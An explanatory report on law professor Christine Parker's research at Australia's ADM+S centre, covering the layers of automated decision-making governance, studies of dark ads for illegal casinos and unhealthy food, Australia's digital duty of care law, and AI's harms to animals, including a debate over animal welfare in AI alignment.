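# Christine Parker's work at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society

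## The Centre and Parker's place in it from 2020

Christine Parker is a professor at Melbourne Law School who studies how governments regulate businesses and why businesses obey or ignore the rules. Since 2020 Parker has been a chief investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), which several Australian universities run together from RMIT University in Melbourne. Parker's research there began with the general question of who governs automated systems and under which laws, then moved on to hidden online advertising, the harm that AI does to ecosystems and animals, and the regulation of AI as a whole.

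Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems, from simple rule-based programs to AI, to make decisions or to shape people's decisions. Julian Thomas, who directs ADM+S, uses the term for computers that apply rules or make predictions, and for technologies as different as deep learning and blockchains.

When UNSW Sydney announced its part in the Centre in October 2019, it gave examples from government and business. The government example was "robodebt", a scheme the welfare agency Centrelink used to look for people it suspected of claiming too much. A computer compared the earnings people had reported with an average worked out from their yearly tax records, and where the two differed the agency could demand money back. The averaging turned out to have no lawful basis. The business example was the social media newsfeed, where software picks the news articles each person sees.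 People who received robodebt notices were told of a decision, but newsfeed users are not notified of the thousands of small choices the software makes and have little to appeal against.

### Money, members and mission

The Australian Research Council, the federal agency that funds research outside medicine, provides the Centre's core funding. UNSW Sydney put the total at A$71.1 million over seven years, of which the federal government would provide A$31.8 million. Universities and partner organisations promised the other A$39.3 million "in funding and in-kind support".

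The Australian Research Council's grant record, *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), lists an award to RMIT of A$31,783,576, or about A$4.5 million a year. The 2021 version of the same record lists A$34,961,933.60. The increase is exactly ten per cent, the rate of Australia's goods and services tax, so the second figure is probably the same money with tax added. The grant was originally to run from January 2020 to December 2026. Its term is now 27 August 2020 to 26 August 2027, although the Centre's home page still gives 2026 as the final year. Work began in August 2020, and the formal launch was on 7 December 2021, as Dela Cruz (2021) reported in *Australian Research Council officially launches the ARC Centre of Excellence*.

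Nine Australian universities, eight universities abroad and 14 industry partners founded the network, according to Dela Cruz (2021), in *2020 Annual Report Published*. ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025* lists eight Australian universities: RMIT, Queensland University of Technology (QUT), Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland, Sydney and New South Wales. It no longer lists Western Sydney University, a founding member. The Centre then had 230 members, including 22 chief investigators, and 20 partner organisations. The partners included consumer and welfare groups, but also Google Australia and the telephone company Telstra, which both use automated systems on a large scale.

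The Centre's stated mission is to develop "responsible, ethical and inclusive" ADM. It calls decision-making responsible when it is done with awareness of its social consequences, ethical when it follows clearly defined rules and principles, and inclusive when it involves the public and brings broad social benefits. These are loose standards. A welfare agency could follow clear rules and still treat people badly, which may be why the Centre asks for all three.

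The Centre divides its work into four research programs according to what goes into an automated system. Data covers how people collect, order and use information. Machines covers design, particularly how a system can be fair or explain its results. People covers those who build such systems and those who live with them. Parker's first project belonged to the fourth program, Institutions, a term the Centre uses very broadly to include contracts, markets, professional norms and technical standards as well as statutes and courts.

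Four focus areas cut across the programs: news and media, health, social services, and mobilities (originally "transport and mobility"). ADM+S chose them partly because automated systems were already common there, and partly because they matched national research priorities. It also reasoned that governments and communities have long pooled resources in these fields to protect people from large risks, so an untested system can damage institutions that people built to reduce harm.

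### Parker's posts

A chief investigator is one of the researchers responsible for carrying out a project under an Australian Research Council grant. The council's *Linkage Program Grant Guidelines* (2024) require each chief investigator to spend at least a fifth of a full-time working week on a centre and to live in Australia for more than half of the project. The grant pays for research fellows, students, travel and equipment, but it cannot pay a chief investigator's salary. The investigator's university normally covers the remaining costs. The rules for the 2020 round may have differed in detail.

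Parker held this post from the start. Melbourne Law School's list of large grants involving its staff, *ARC Centre of Excellence*, names Parker and Megan Richardson as the University of Melbourne's chief investigators on the award that began in 2020. By 2025 the university had three chief investigators at the Centre: Parker, the computer scientist Christopher Leckie and the law scholar Jake Goldenfein. Parker also sat on the Executive Committee that year, with a say over the Centre's research projects, budgets and staffing.

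Parker's other title is node lead. A node is the part of the Centre at one member university, and the node lead heads the Centre's work there. The title is the Centre's own, as the council's guidelines provide only for a centre director, chief investigators, and partner investigators from outside organisations. UNSW Sydney described the equivalent job on its campus as convening the node. ADM+S (2026) described Parker as the Melbourne node lead in August 2026.

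The University of Melbourne made Parker a Redmond Barry Distinguished Professor, one of its highest titles, which it gave to six professors in 2026. In its announcement of the honour, ADM+S credited her with more than A$33 million in competitive research funding. That total probably includes the Centre's whole grant of A$31.8 million, which Parker shares with the other chief investigators, so it is a poor measure of her own funding.

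### Regulating how companies regulate themselves

ADM+S's profile *Christine Parker* describes her earlier research on how and why businesses comply with their legal, social and environmental duties, and on what difference enforcement makes. Little of this work was about computers. Her best-known book from the period is *The Open Corporation: Effective Self-Regulation and Democracy* (2002). It starts from the problem that no regulator can write a rule for every act inside a large company, or watch them all, so the company's own managers, lawyers and compliance staff do much of the daily work of keeping it within the law. But a company that answers only to itself may produce an impressive code of conduct without changing what it does.

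Parker's answer was meta-regulation, regulation that oversees how companies regulate themselves, rather than prescribing each act. For example, an ordinary rule on misleading advertisements forbids false claims, and the regulator steps in after someone has made one. Under meta-regulation, the company must also have a working method for catching false claims before publication, and the regulator tests that method. "Open" in the book's title means that employees, customers and other people the company affects should also be able to challenge what it does. This is the democratic part of her proposal, since a company could otherwise satisfy its regulator in private without anyone else having a say.

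The obvious weakness of relying on a company's own checks is that the regulator has to tell a working compliance system from one that exists only on paper. Parker spent much of the following decade studying this problem empirically. With Vibeke Nielsen, Parker edited *Explaining Compliance* (2011), a collection of studies of how and why businesses do and do not comply with the law. Automated systems make the problem worse, because a company that runs a scoring or ranking system knows far more about it than any outsider and can change it overnight. A regulator who relies on the company's checks therefore needs some independent way to test them.

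Parker's 2021 chapter *From responsive regulation to ecological compliance* took meta-regulation in a new direction. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Christine Parker* lists it among the highlights of Parker's work. Under responsive regulation, an older theory, a regulator begins with persuasion and moves to heavier penalties only if a firm will not cooperate. This can help get firms to follow the rules, but those rules may permit a great deal of environmental damage. The chapter's subtitle includes the phrase "the existential challenge of corporate compliance", and ecological regulation reflects the same concern. Parker and the criminologist Fiona Haines propose in ecological regulation that business regulation should start from the ecosystems on which business depends.

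### Governing ADM Use and its three layers

Parker's first project at the Centre was Governing ADM Use, now complete. ADM+S's *Governing ADM Use* describes it as an "umbrella" project meant to seed the work of the Institutions program. Its main idea is that ADM is governed in several layers. One layer covers government's own use of ADM, and another is government's rules on commercial use. The last is all the other law that bears on either: privacy, consumer, competition, workplace, environmental and planning law, and energy regulation.

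To see how the layers fit together, suppose a state government uses software to score applications for grants to households that cannot pay their electricity bills. An electricity retailer buys similar software to decide which late payers it offers a payment plan and which it refers to a debt collector.

The rules on government's own use apply to the grants office. A court or tribunal can ask whether the law that set up the grants allows officials to rely on a score, whether they must give reasons when they refuse a household, and whether the household can ask a person to look again and depart from the score. It can ask this of a public agency because the agency acts under powers that parliament gave it.

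The retailer has no such powers, and most of those duties do not apply to it, even if it uses the same software, so government has to regulate it from outside. Government could require the company to test the score for errors that affect particular groups, or to tell customers when software has made the choice. Parker's older idea suits this kind of regulation well, because a regulator could demand a sound testing process and inspect it without writing the scoring rules itself.

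Laws written without scoring software in mind also apply to it. Privacy law limits the payment records that the retailer may feed into the score or pass to the state. If the retailer promises to consider every customer's circumstances but leaves the matter to a computer, it may mislead them under consumer law. Energy law sets conditions for cutting off a household's supply, whatever the score. Workplace safety law is relevant to the call-centre staff who have to meet the targets that the software produces. Planning and environmental law affect where the data centre that runs the software can be built and how much water it may draw.

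The example also shows why reforming one layer can leave the harm in place. The grants office might give perfect reasons and a quick review, but still refuse a family because of a wrong payment record from the retailer. The family's real remedy would then be in privacy law. The model is useful for finding such problems, but it does not settle which law should give way when two conflict, and its last layer is so broad that it covers much of business regulation.

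Sources differ on who led the project. ADM+S lists Parker and Richardson as joint leads of a team of ten. Melbourne Law School's *Governing ADM Use* lists Parker as the only lead, with Haines and Loup Cellard, and describes a narrower study of commercial ADM and sustainability. That study is probably one strand of the larger project, since *Governing ADM Use* places it in a single workstream of the Institutions program.

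The fields and publications of the ten give a fair idea of how they divided the work, which the Centre's summary does not describe. Melbourne Law School's *Megan Richardson* lists intellectual property, privacy and personality rights among Richardson's subjects, and Richardson's article for the project dealt with blockchain, fashion and the "right to know". Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney led most of the submissions to government on privacy and data. Goldenfein joined Weatherall and Parker in one of these, on the Online Privacy Bill. Haines worked with Parker on companies and ecology, Cellard wrote on how to study algorithms ethnographically, and Aitor Jiménez wrote on "the crimes of digital capitalism". Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham was the overseas partner, and Melbourne Law School's *Collaborators* also lists Yeung as working with Parker and Haines on data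 centres. José-Miguel Bello y Villarino at Sydney and Henry Fraser at QUT were the project's research fellows.

The project's list of publications has 13 items from 2021 to 2023, which cover the three layers unevenly. Only one title is plainly about a government system, Weatherall's submission on the Commonwealth's digital identity framework. Government use got closer attention elsewhere in the Centre. ADM+S's *Annual Reports* include, for 2023, a NSW Ombudsman report that identified over 270 ADM systems in government. Most of the Governing ADM Use list belongs to the outer layer. Weatherall is an author of six items, all on data, privacy or digital markets. Parker is an author of five, but only the Online Privacy Bill submission is on those subjects. Three of her others concern companies, climate change and the move to a low-carbon economy, and the fifth, with the philosopher Simon Coghlan,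 is about the harm that AI does to animals.

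## Making targeted advertising visible and platforms answerable, 2021 to 2026

Social media advertising is a good example of an automated system that outsiders can hardly check. Anyone, including regulators, journalists and rival companies, can see a casino's billboard or television commercial. But Facebook picks ads separately for each user, so an illegal ad may reach only people who have no reason to suspect it is illegal.

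Researchers call an online advertisement a dark ad if only the people it targets can see it. Usually, no public archive keeps a copy. In *Addressing the Accountability Gap*, Parker, Albarrán-Torres and colleagues (2023) say these ads are also dark because platforms do not explain how they choose who sees each one. Machine-learning software makes that choice using data about users and how earlier ads performed. Even a complete archive of the ads would not show whether someone who clicks on one betting ad then gets ten more, or whether the ads arrive just before a big football match.

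Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publish searchable ad libraries. In 2023 these were of limited use to researchers. Except for a narrow class of political ads, they kept most ads only briefly and gave no information about targeting, spending or reach.

### How the Ad Observatory works

The Centre launched the Australian Ad Observatory in October 2021 to improve observability, the ability of outsiders to see how a platform's systems behave over time, beyond what the platform chooses to disclose. Mark Andrejevic of Monash University leads the project, and ADM+S's *The Australian Ad Observatory Project* lists Parker as one of five chief investigators working with him. Judging by the publications, Parker mainly worked on the legal questions of which ads broke the law, why the law had failed to stop them and how to change it.

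The Observatory relies on data donation, in which volunteers share what a platform shows them. Each volunteer installs a desktop browser extension that copies posts labelled "sponsored" from their Facebook newsfeed for the Observatory. The extension takes no personal information from the volunteer's computer or profile. Volunteers can look through their own ads on a personal dashboard, and approved researchers can search, filter and sort the whole collection. The researchers also get anonymous demographic details and the reasons Facebook gives for showing an ad, such as the user's location. New York University and the news organisation ProPublica had built similar tools earlier.

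The extension cannot capture ads on phones, and it misses any paid promotion that Facebook has not labelled. In a January 2025 talk, *Improving the Observability of Platform-Based Advertising*, Parker described two other methods the Observatory uses. One gathers data directly from the platforms' ad libraries, and the other is a phone app that captures what appears on a volunteer's screen, with privacy protections. The libraries can cover far more ads than a few thousand volunteers will ever see, but only the volunteers' data can show which ads reach which people.

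Published counts of the collection differ. The 2023 gambling paper reports more than 750,000 ads from more than 2,000 users, while the Centre's undated project page reports more than 700,000 observations of more than 300,000 unique ads, from over 1,900 volunteers. The page's totals are lower than the paper's, so they are probably older, although the page also lists a publication from June 2024. The paper's 750,000 ads are probably observations rather than unique ads. If Facebook shows the same ad to 50 volunteers, the Observatory records 50 observations of one ad.

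### Four ads for an illegal casino

Australia's Interactive Gambling Act 2001 bans companies from offering online casino games for money to people in the country or advertising them there. Companies that break the law can be fined up to A$10.3 million a day. Parker and seven co-authors, one of them a reporter at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), used the Observatory to look for such ads.

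They searched the collection for common gambling words such as "casino", "slots" and "pokie", the Australian word for a slot machine. They then went through the results by hand and traced each advertiser's name, company and home country. Finally, they compared the advertisers with a public list of blocked gambling websites kept by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which enforces the Act.

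The search turned up four ads for BitStarz, an offshore "crypto casino" that takes Australian dollars as well as bitcoin. Facebook had shown them to at least four users in July and August 2022. According to Facebook's explanation, these users saw the ads because they were in Australia. The pictures included Australian flags, a common trick to make a casino look officially approved. ACMA had already found in 2021 that BitStarz was serving Australians illegally, warned it to stop, and put its website and seven copies on the blocked list. ACMA had also issued 48 formal warnings to the parent company, Dama N.V., which is registered in Curaçao.

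Four ads are a very small sample, and Parker and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The volunteers had chosen to take part, and the extension recorded only what they saw on a computer. The study therefore cannot establish how common illegal casino ads were, or whether Facebook was directing them at people with gambling problems. The four ads were still enough to show that the safeguards had failed, because Facebook ran them even though they prominently named BitStarz, which was on a public list of illegal casinos.

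Later research at the Centre looked at who receives these ads. ADM+S's *Project Media Coverage* includes reports from November 2024 that people at high risk of harm from gambling or alcohol were seeing ads for these products many times in a short period. Software that shows more betting ads to whoever responds to them could produce this pattern even if no advertiser set out to find vulnerable people.

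### Why the law did not stop the ads

ACMA's best tool was its power to ask internet providers to block a casino's website. It had about 700 sites on its list, and it reported that about half of the casinos left the Australian market after a block. Most of the others opened copies of their sites at new addresses. They then had to tell gamblers the new addresses, which they could do through advertising, and ACMA had no power to ask Facebook to take down the ads.

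The ban on advertising had a gap too. Under the Act, a website publishes an ad in Australia only if most of its visitors are likely to be in Australia. An Australian newspaper that ran the BitStarz ad on its website would plainly break the law, but Facebook could probably show the same ad only to Australians without breaking it, because most of its users live elsewhere. ACMA accepted that the rule "potentially" left out global platforms. This was uncertain because a court might treat Facebook as several regional websites instead of one.

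Meta told the ABC that its policy requires gambling advertisers to follow local law and get Meta's authorisation before they advertise. It then confirmed that it had authorised this advertiser, so Parker and colleagues treat the case as a failure to carry out the policy. Meta could have checked the casino's name against ACMA's list in a few seconds. It remained unclear what evidence the advertiser gave and whether anyone at Meta looked at it.

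The authors proposed four remedies:

- A platform should be liable under a country's law if it publishes an ad targeted at people there and was able to know and control who received it. Australia would have to repeal the majority-of-visitors test.
- Platforms should have to remove illegal ads quickly once they know about them, as under the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022.
- Meta should answer for claiming to have safeguards that do not work, possibly through a case for misleading conduct. Australia's consumer regulator was then suing Meta over cryptocurrency scam ads.
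- Platforms should disclose which ads they accept, how they target them and how their algorithms deliver them.

The removal duty would do little against dark ads without the disclosure that the authors also want, because a platform can say it did not know about an ad that nobody reported. The Digital Services Act includes both. Article 39 requires very large platforms to keep a public library of all their ads, with information about targeting. The Act also requires platforms to tell users who paid for an ad and the main reasons they are seeing it, and it bans ads to children that rely on profiling. On removal, the Act is a little weaker than the authors' description suggests. A platform that knows about illegal content and does nothing loses its protection from liability, but the Act does not directly order it to remove the content.

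Parker and colleagues also expect archives to become harder to use as advertisers generate many versions of each ad for different people. The same problem would make it harder to enforce a complete ban on online gambling ads, which an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in 2023, because someone would still have to find the ads that broke the ban.

Scam law has since moved in the direction they wanted. The Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 lets the Australian government require businesses in chosen sectors, including digital platforms, to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The Act does not deal with casinos that pay out honestly but operate in Australia illegally.

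### Green claims and unhealthy food

The Observatory also studied green advertising, where claims are hard to judge even in plain view, unlike the BitStarz ads, which were easy to judge once someone had found them. For *Seeing Green*, a report published in late 2023, researchers analysed nearly 9,000 green claims in social media ads. Advertisers described power companies as "carbon neutral", electronics as "for the planet" and clothing as "circular". Parker told the ABC that it can be almost impossible for consumers to find out whether a brand really is green.

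The number suggests that vague claims are common in the ads volunteers see, but it doesn't measure how many are false, which would require investigating each company's supply chain or emissions. The report's recommendation to make businesses responsible for backing up their claims fits this problem fairly well. In January 2024, after a public review, the advertisers' own association released a draft code on environmental claims. This is self-regulation, and under Parker's older idea of meta-regulation, somebody outside the industry would still need to test whether it works.

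In *Unhealthy food advertising on social media* (2025), Tanita Northcott and colleagues, including Parker, used the Observatory's collection to study how unhealthy food brands advertise and who gets the ads. They found signs that the ads, especially those for fast food, were targeting people aged 18 to 24, particularly young men. Some ads used cartoon characters or links to popular sports, and others made environmental claims.

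Unlike the evidence about young men, the evidence about children comes from what the ads look like. It shows that the ads may appeal to children, but not how many children saw them. The Centre's media page blurs this distinction when it describes the ads as "disproportionately targeted at children". Northcott and colleagues recommend a broad ban on online advertising of unhealthy food, to protect adults as well as children. A ban limited to children's ads would miss the young adults in their data, and platforms would have to decide which ads count as children's.

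### A human-rights case against food advertising

Most of these food ads are legal, so the remedies from the gambling study do not cover them. In October 2026, Parker, Madeleine Stirling and Hope Johnson proposed a different basis for regulation in *The right to a healthy online environment*. Public health researchers use "determinant of health" for conditions outside medicine, such as housing and income, that affect people's health. The paper calls the advertising environment that platforms create an "algorithmic determinant of health" when it promotes unhealthy diets. Because one burger ad does little harm, Parker and her co-authors are concerned with the whole flow of ads a person receives.

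Their test, which comes from human rights, is whether governments and platforms are each protecting people from flows of food marketing that damage health. They applied it to the policies of twelve major platforms that depend on advertising and concluded that the policies do not meet the platforms' human rights obligations. They therefore want governments to regulate, and suggest that the same approach could work for gambling and alcohol.

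If a policy review finds that a platform has no rule on marketing unhealthy food to children, the platform is probably not protecting them. A good rule would be only weak evidence that a platform protects children, because Meta had a sensible rule on casinos and authorised BitStarz anyway.

Platforms can also dispute that they have any such obligations, because human rights treaties bind governments. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give companies a responsibility to respect rights, which is weaker than a legal duty. This objection weakens the verdict on the twelve platforms more than the case for regulation, since governments do have legal duties to protect health.

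Food and marketing businesses object that an accurate ad for a lawful product needs no further regulation. That is a reasonable defence of a single ad, but it does not answer a complaint about hundreds of them. That complaint needs evidence that seeing so many ads changes what people eat. The evidence is strong for children. The EU Food Policy Coalition's *Protecting Europe’s children from unhealthy food marketing* (2026) cites a World Health Organization finding of "unequivocal" evidence that such marketing is related to childhood obesity. A ban that also covers adults needs more argument, because adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves what to eat and look at.

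Platforms have long argued more broadly that they are a "mere conduit" for what other people publish. That defence is least convincing for advertising, because Meta sells the space, authorises some of the advertisers and runs the software that picks the audience.

Parker, Stirling and Johnson consider laws like the UK's Online Safety Act too narrow for food marketing. They find a digital duty of care more promising, meaning a legal duty on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from their services. They see such a duty in the EU's Digital Services Act, although that Act does not use the phrase and the UK Act does impose "duties of care". The Acts differ mainly in the harms they cover. The UK Act focuses on illegal content and content harmful to children. The EU Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks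 to public health, and this could cover a flow of legal food ads.

But the EU's broad approach has not yet solved the problem. In November 2026, four years after the EU passed the Act, the EU Food Policy Coalition was still asking the European Commission for common rules on food marketing, because protection "remains fragmented across Member States". A general duty may let a regulator act on food ads, but it doesn't set a limit on how many a platform can show.

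### Australia's digital duty of care

The Australian government announced its own digital duty of care in November 2024, after a review of the Online Safety Act recommended one. The existing law concentrated on removing harmful material. *Digital duty of care for Australia*, a government paper from May 2026, proposed an approach close to meta-regulation, in which services should regularly assess their risks, take steps to reduce them and report on whether the steps worked.

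Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026), a report from the American network ABC News. A deal with the Greens raised the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. The law is also meant to let people sue platforms for harm. Tina Popa, an RMIT law scholar quoted in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), expects the right to sue to influence the largest companies where fines alone might not. Anyone suing over ads will still have to prove what a platform showed them, perhaps years earlier.

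Australia now has a duty of care in name, but the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), was much narrower than the duty Parker, Stirling and Johnson favour. For adults, it listed "seriously harmful" material, such as child sexual abuse, threats of violence and encouragement of suicide. For children, it added pornography, bullying and material that encourages disordered eating, among other things. Neither list named gambling, alcohol or food marketing. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so the final lists may differ in detail.

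Michael Davis, a law researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), argued that lists like these would lead platforms to keep taking down individual posts instead of changing their systems. Davis also pointed out that the draft protected children, but not adults, from harmful design features such as recommendation software. This gap is serious for dark ads because the harm Parker and colleagues describe comes largely from the system that selects the ads.

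Parts of the draft could still apply to harmful advertising. It covered material that promotes a criminal offence, which might include an ad for an illegal casino, though not one for a legal betting company. The minister could add new kinds of harmful material after taking advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator. Services would also have to assess "all reasonably foreseeable risks", which goes beyond the harms in the duty itself, according to *Digital duty of care*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons. A regulator could perhaps use this requirement to ask a platform how its advertising affects people's health.

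The draft also gave the Commissioner the power to order app stores and search engines to remove advertising for apps that create fake nude images, as well as the apps themselves. ACMA had lacked such a power in the BitStarz case. The government evidently saw that blocking a harmful product works poorly if its ads stay up, but it did not extend the power to casinos or social media.

Observability may improve further. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists schemes for research access to data among the bill's main provisions. Depending on the schemes' terms, platforms might give researchers some of the data that the Observatory has had to collect from volunteers.

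"My Feed, My Way" is the part of the law that most users will notice. Under the plan, platforms must send new and existing users a notice asking whether they want their default feed to include content that an algorithm recommends for them personally (Prime Minister of Australia, *My feed, My Way*, 2026). It is unclear whether opting out would also stop targeted ads. The draft defined a recommender feature as one that selects material using information linked to a user's account, and a targeted ad seems to fit that definition. But the government presented the plan as a choice about the feed, and platforms have a strong financial reason to read it as covering only the feed and not ads.

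The main political objection is that the law will lead to censorship. The US ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms and very large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* objected to the draft partly because it left too much power with the communications minister. This is a fair worry about political speech. It is also awkward for anyone who wants the duty to cover food or gambling ads, since the most direct way to add them is through the minister's power to add harms. A separate advertising law would avoid some of the problem because it could restrict paid promotion of particular products without restricting what users say to each other.

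Under the draft, the duty would start twelve months after royal assent. If Parliament kept that timetable, platforms will have to comply from about the end of 2027. The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election.

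## Harm to ecosystems and animals as a question for AI regulation, 2022 to 2026

Parker has studied the harm that AI does to animals and ecosystems, a kind of harm that most AI rules leave out. This work draws on Parker and Haines's idea of ecological regulation, which starts from ecosystems rather than companies.

### Climate change as more than a company risk

In 2022 Parker, both with Haines and alone, criticised the habit of treating climate change as a matter of corporate governance, the system by which directors run a company and answer to its investors. Directors who take this approach assess and report how floods, carbon prices or lawsuits could hurt the company. They can do so honestly while the company emits as much as before, because nothing in the approach limits emissions.

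Ecological regulation considers the ecosystem before the business. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a dry region. As a matter of corporate governance, its directors would report water shortages as a risk to the business. An ecological regulator would first work out how much water the towns, farms and wildlife along the river need, and then decide how much, if any, the data centre could take.

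This is hard in practice because scientists may disagree about how much water a river can lose, and several authorities may share the decision. The example also shows a limit of meta-regulation, Parker's earlier idea. A company can check its own advertisements for false claims, but it cannot tell from its own records whether a river can also supply all its neighbours, so somebody outside the company has to add up the demands on the river.

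AI adds to those demands through the energy, water and minerals its hardware needs. It also changes what people can do to land and animals, for example by helping oil companies locate hard-to-find deposits or letting farmers keep more livestock with fewer workers.

### Five kinds of harm to animals

Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, sorted AI's harms to animals into five categories adapted from the animal welfare scientist David Fraser. They consider harm to individual sentient animals, meaning those that can feel pain or pleasure, rather than harm to species. They count an animal as harmed when something sets back its interests, which can include missing out on good things such as play or company.

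**Illegal or widely condemned harm.** Poachers in South African game parks have tried to hack the tracking technology that rangers use to monitor endangered animals. A 2015 case is harder to classify. The Western Australian government ordered the killing of a great white shark, a protected species, after a scientific tag showed it was near a beach. The government considered this use of the data justified, but the scientists had tagged the shark for conservation research.

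The main example of legal and accepted harm is automated livestock farming. Sensors in a shed record the animals, software picks out signs of illness such as coughing or loss of appetite, and the system gives medicine or changes the feed without waiting for a farmer. Sick animals may get help sooner, but the system also makes it easier to confine more animals more closely, and Coghlan and Parker fear it will entrench industrial farming.

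**Unintentional direct harm.** During tests in Australia, Volvo found that the way kangaroos hop confused its self-driving software, which it had trained in the northern hemisphere. An automated feeder could also give animals the wrong dose of medicine for reasons its programmers cannot work out, and people might not notice until the animals fell ill.

Coghlan and Parker's category of unintentional indirect harm includes the destruction of habitat by mines, data centres and electronic waste. Farmers who leave daily care to machines may also lose the ability to notice when an animal is unwell. Software can spread the attitude that animals do not matter, for instance when a video platform recommends clips of cruelty. The category also includes targeted advertising, because fast-food ads increase demand for factory-farmed meat and betting ads support horse and dog racing. The ads that Parker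 studied through the Ad Observatory may therefore harm animals as well as the people who see them.

AI could benefit animals by improving veterinary medicine, replacing some animal experiments or helping cars avoid wildlife. If drug companies neglect veterinary AI because other products make more money, animals miss out on treatment.

The examples show how harm can happen but not how often it does. Coghlan and Parker took them from a selective review of research and journalism up to mid-2022. Some are predictions, and others, including the shark's tag, involve tracking devices more than AI.

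The categories also overlap. A self-driving car that does not avoid rabbits causes accepted harm if its designers chose speed over small animals, and unintentional harm if they never thought about rabbits. The overlap matters because Coghlan and Parker suggest different legal responses to different harms. Laws against cruelty might deal with intentional harm, and design standards might deal with direct accidents. For indirect harm, governments might need new ways to monitor the effects, and might have to ask whether some systems should exist.

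Animal cruelty law is much better suited to dealing with poaching than with farming. Close confinement of livestock is often lawful, so a government that wanted to stop AI from making confinement worse would first have to change its farming standards.

People may also disagree about whether a particular system does harm. Coghlan and Parker imagine one that keeps animals closely confined but gives them many pleasures and little pain. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter might approve of it, but someone who also values freedom, natural behaviour and relationships would not. The framework is neutral between these views, so people with different views can use it, but it leaves a regulator without an answer in the hardest cases.

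### Whether to start with harms or benefits

The philosopher Leonie Bossert criticised the framework in 2023 for concentrating on harm. Bossert argued that this focus could encourage a "reductionist perspective" on animals, which equates a good life with the absence of suffering, and proposed a framework that also covers benefits.

In *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI*, Coghlan and Parker (2024) accepted much of this, agreeing that a benefits framework would be useful and that "do no harm" is an inadequate account of what people owe to animals. But they pointed out that their definition of harm already includes the loss of good things, so it depends on an idea of a good life.

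They also gave two reasons for starting with harm. First, a company that makes delivery robots normally has a duty not to make birds' lives worse, even if it has no particular duty to improve them. Second, AI laws increasingly require companies to assess risks, so regulators can use a list of harms straight away.

The second reason is more convincing, because utilitarians, who judge actions only by their results, may not accept that failing to help is less serious than harming. Still, a risk assessment will protect animals only if risks to animals count under the law.

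### Animals in AI ethics guidelines

Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, found that organisations had published hundreds of sets of AI principles, very few of which considered animals. The Australian government's principles refer to "human, societal and environmental wellbeing". A company could satisfy that wording by cutting its electricity use and still sell software that helps farmers crowd pigs together.

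In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Union asked developers to consider risks to animals, but its AI Act of 2024 does not mention them. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act, published in 2025 for makers of general-purpose models, gives "non-human welfare" as an example of a risk they should look for.

Coghlan and colleagues answer five objections to including animals. They answer the claim that AI hardly affects animals with examples like those in the 2023 framework. They answer the claim that people have no duties to animals by arguing that suffering matters whoever feels it, and that nobody dismisses the suffering of humans who, like animals, lack advanced reasoning.

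Another objection is that human needs should come first. The authors reply that compassion for animals need not reduce compassion for people, and that human and animal interests often coincide. Intensive farming, for example, harms animals and raises the risk of new pandemics. This reply is weaker where the interests conflict, as they may over cheap meat or some medical experiments. The authors argue that animals' interests carry substantial weight but do not say how much, so their argument supports considering animals without settling whose interests should prevail.

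The fourth objection is that people disagree too much about animals for a guideline to take a position. Coghlan and colleagues answer that disagreement does not justify silence about serious harm, but they accept that an organisation might choose a moderate rule over a better one if more people would follow it.

The most serious objection is that voluntary guidelines do nothing, or let companies look ethical while avoiding regulation. The authors concede much of this. They cite an experiment in which reading an ethics code did not change how engineers and students answered questions about technology, and they expect many companies to take animals seriously only when enforceable law makes them.

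They argue that guidelines are useful because animals are so easily overlooked that even a mention helps. Staff can also hold an employer to its public promises, as Google employees did when they protested against the company's work on military AI. A firm that sells animal-monitoring equipment with false promises about welfare might face a claim for misleading conduct. Guidelines can also later supply the content of laws, though the EU's experience is mixed evidence for this. Advocates used the 2019 guidelines to get animals into the 2025 code, which is voluntary, but they did not get animals into the Act.

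The authors want guidelines to state that sentient animals matter for their own sake, and to extend principles such as safety and transparency to them. They also propose guardians, based partly on the committees that review animal experiments, for animal data and for AI models trained on it. A guardian might let veterinary researchers use a database of cows' health records but refuse a company that wanted to use it to fit more cows into a shed. In the shark case, a guardian could have objected before the government used the tag data.

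### How far "basic" concern should go

AI alignment usually means making AI systems follow human intentions, preferences or values. Peter Singer, Yip Fai Tse and colleagues argued in *AI Alignment* (2025) that developers should also give their systems "a basic level of concern for animal welfare". They based this on the principle that people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice.

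When someone asks a chatbot how to get rats out of a shed, it could suggest sealing the holes before suggesting glue traps, with almost no burden on anyone. Software that manages a pig farm is a harder case. Giving each pig more space could cost the farmer a lot, so the principle might require very little where the most animals suffer.

Coghlan and Parker called for more than this minimum in their response, *Beyond 'Basic' AI-Animal Alignment* (2026). Singer, Tse and colleagues conceded the main point in their reply, *Navigating AI-Animal Alignment* (2026). They said they had chosen "basic" alignment for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for practical reasons, not because they thought concern for animals should stop there. They agreed that the right level depends on what the AI is for. On that view, a system that controls animals' food and living space could have to meet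 a higher standard than a general chatbot.

On the page *Research*, Adrià Rodríguez Moret, who co-wrote the reply with three others, sums up its position as an "incrementalist requirement": developers should go beyond basic alignment as this becomes "both feasible and desirable". The two sides are now close in principle, but much depends on who decides what is feasible, because companies would have a commercial reason to stay at the basic level.

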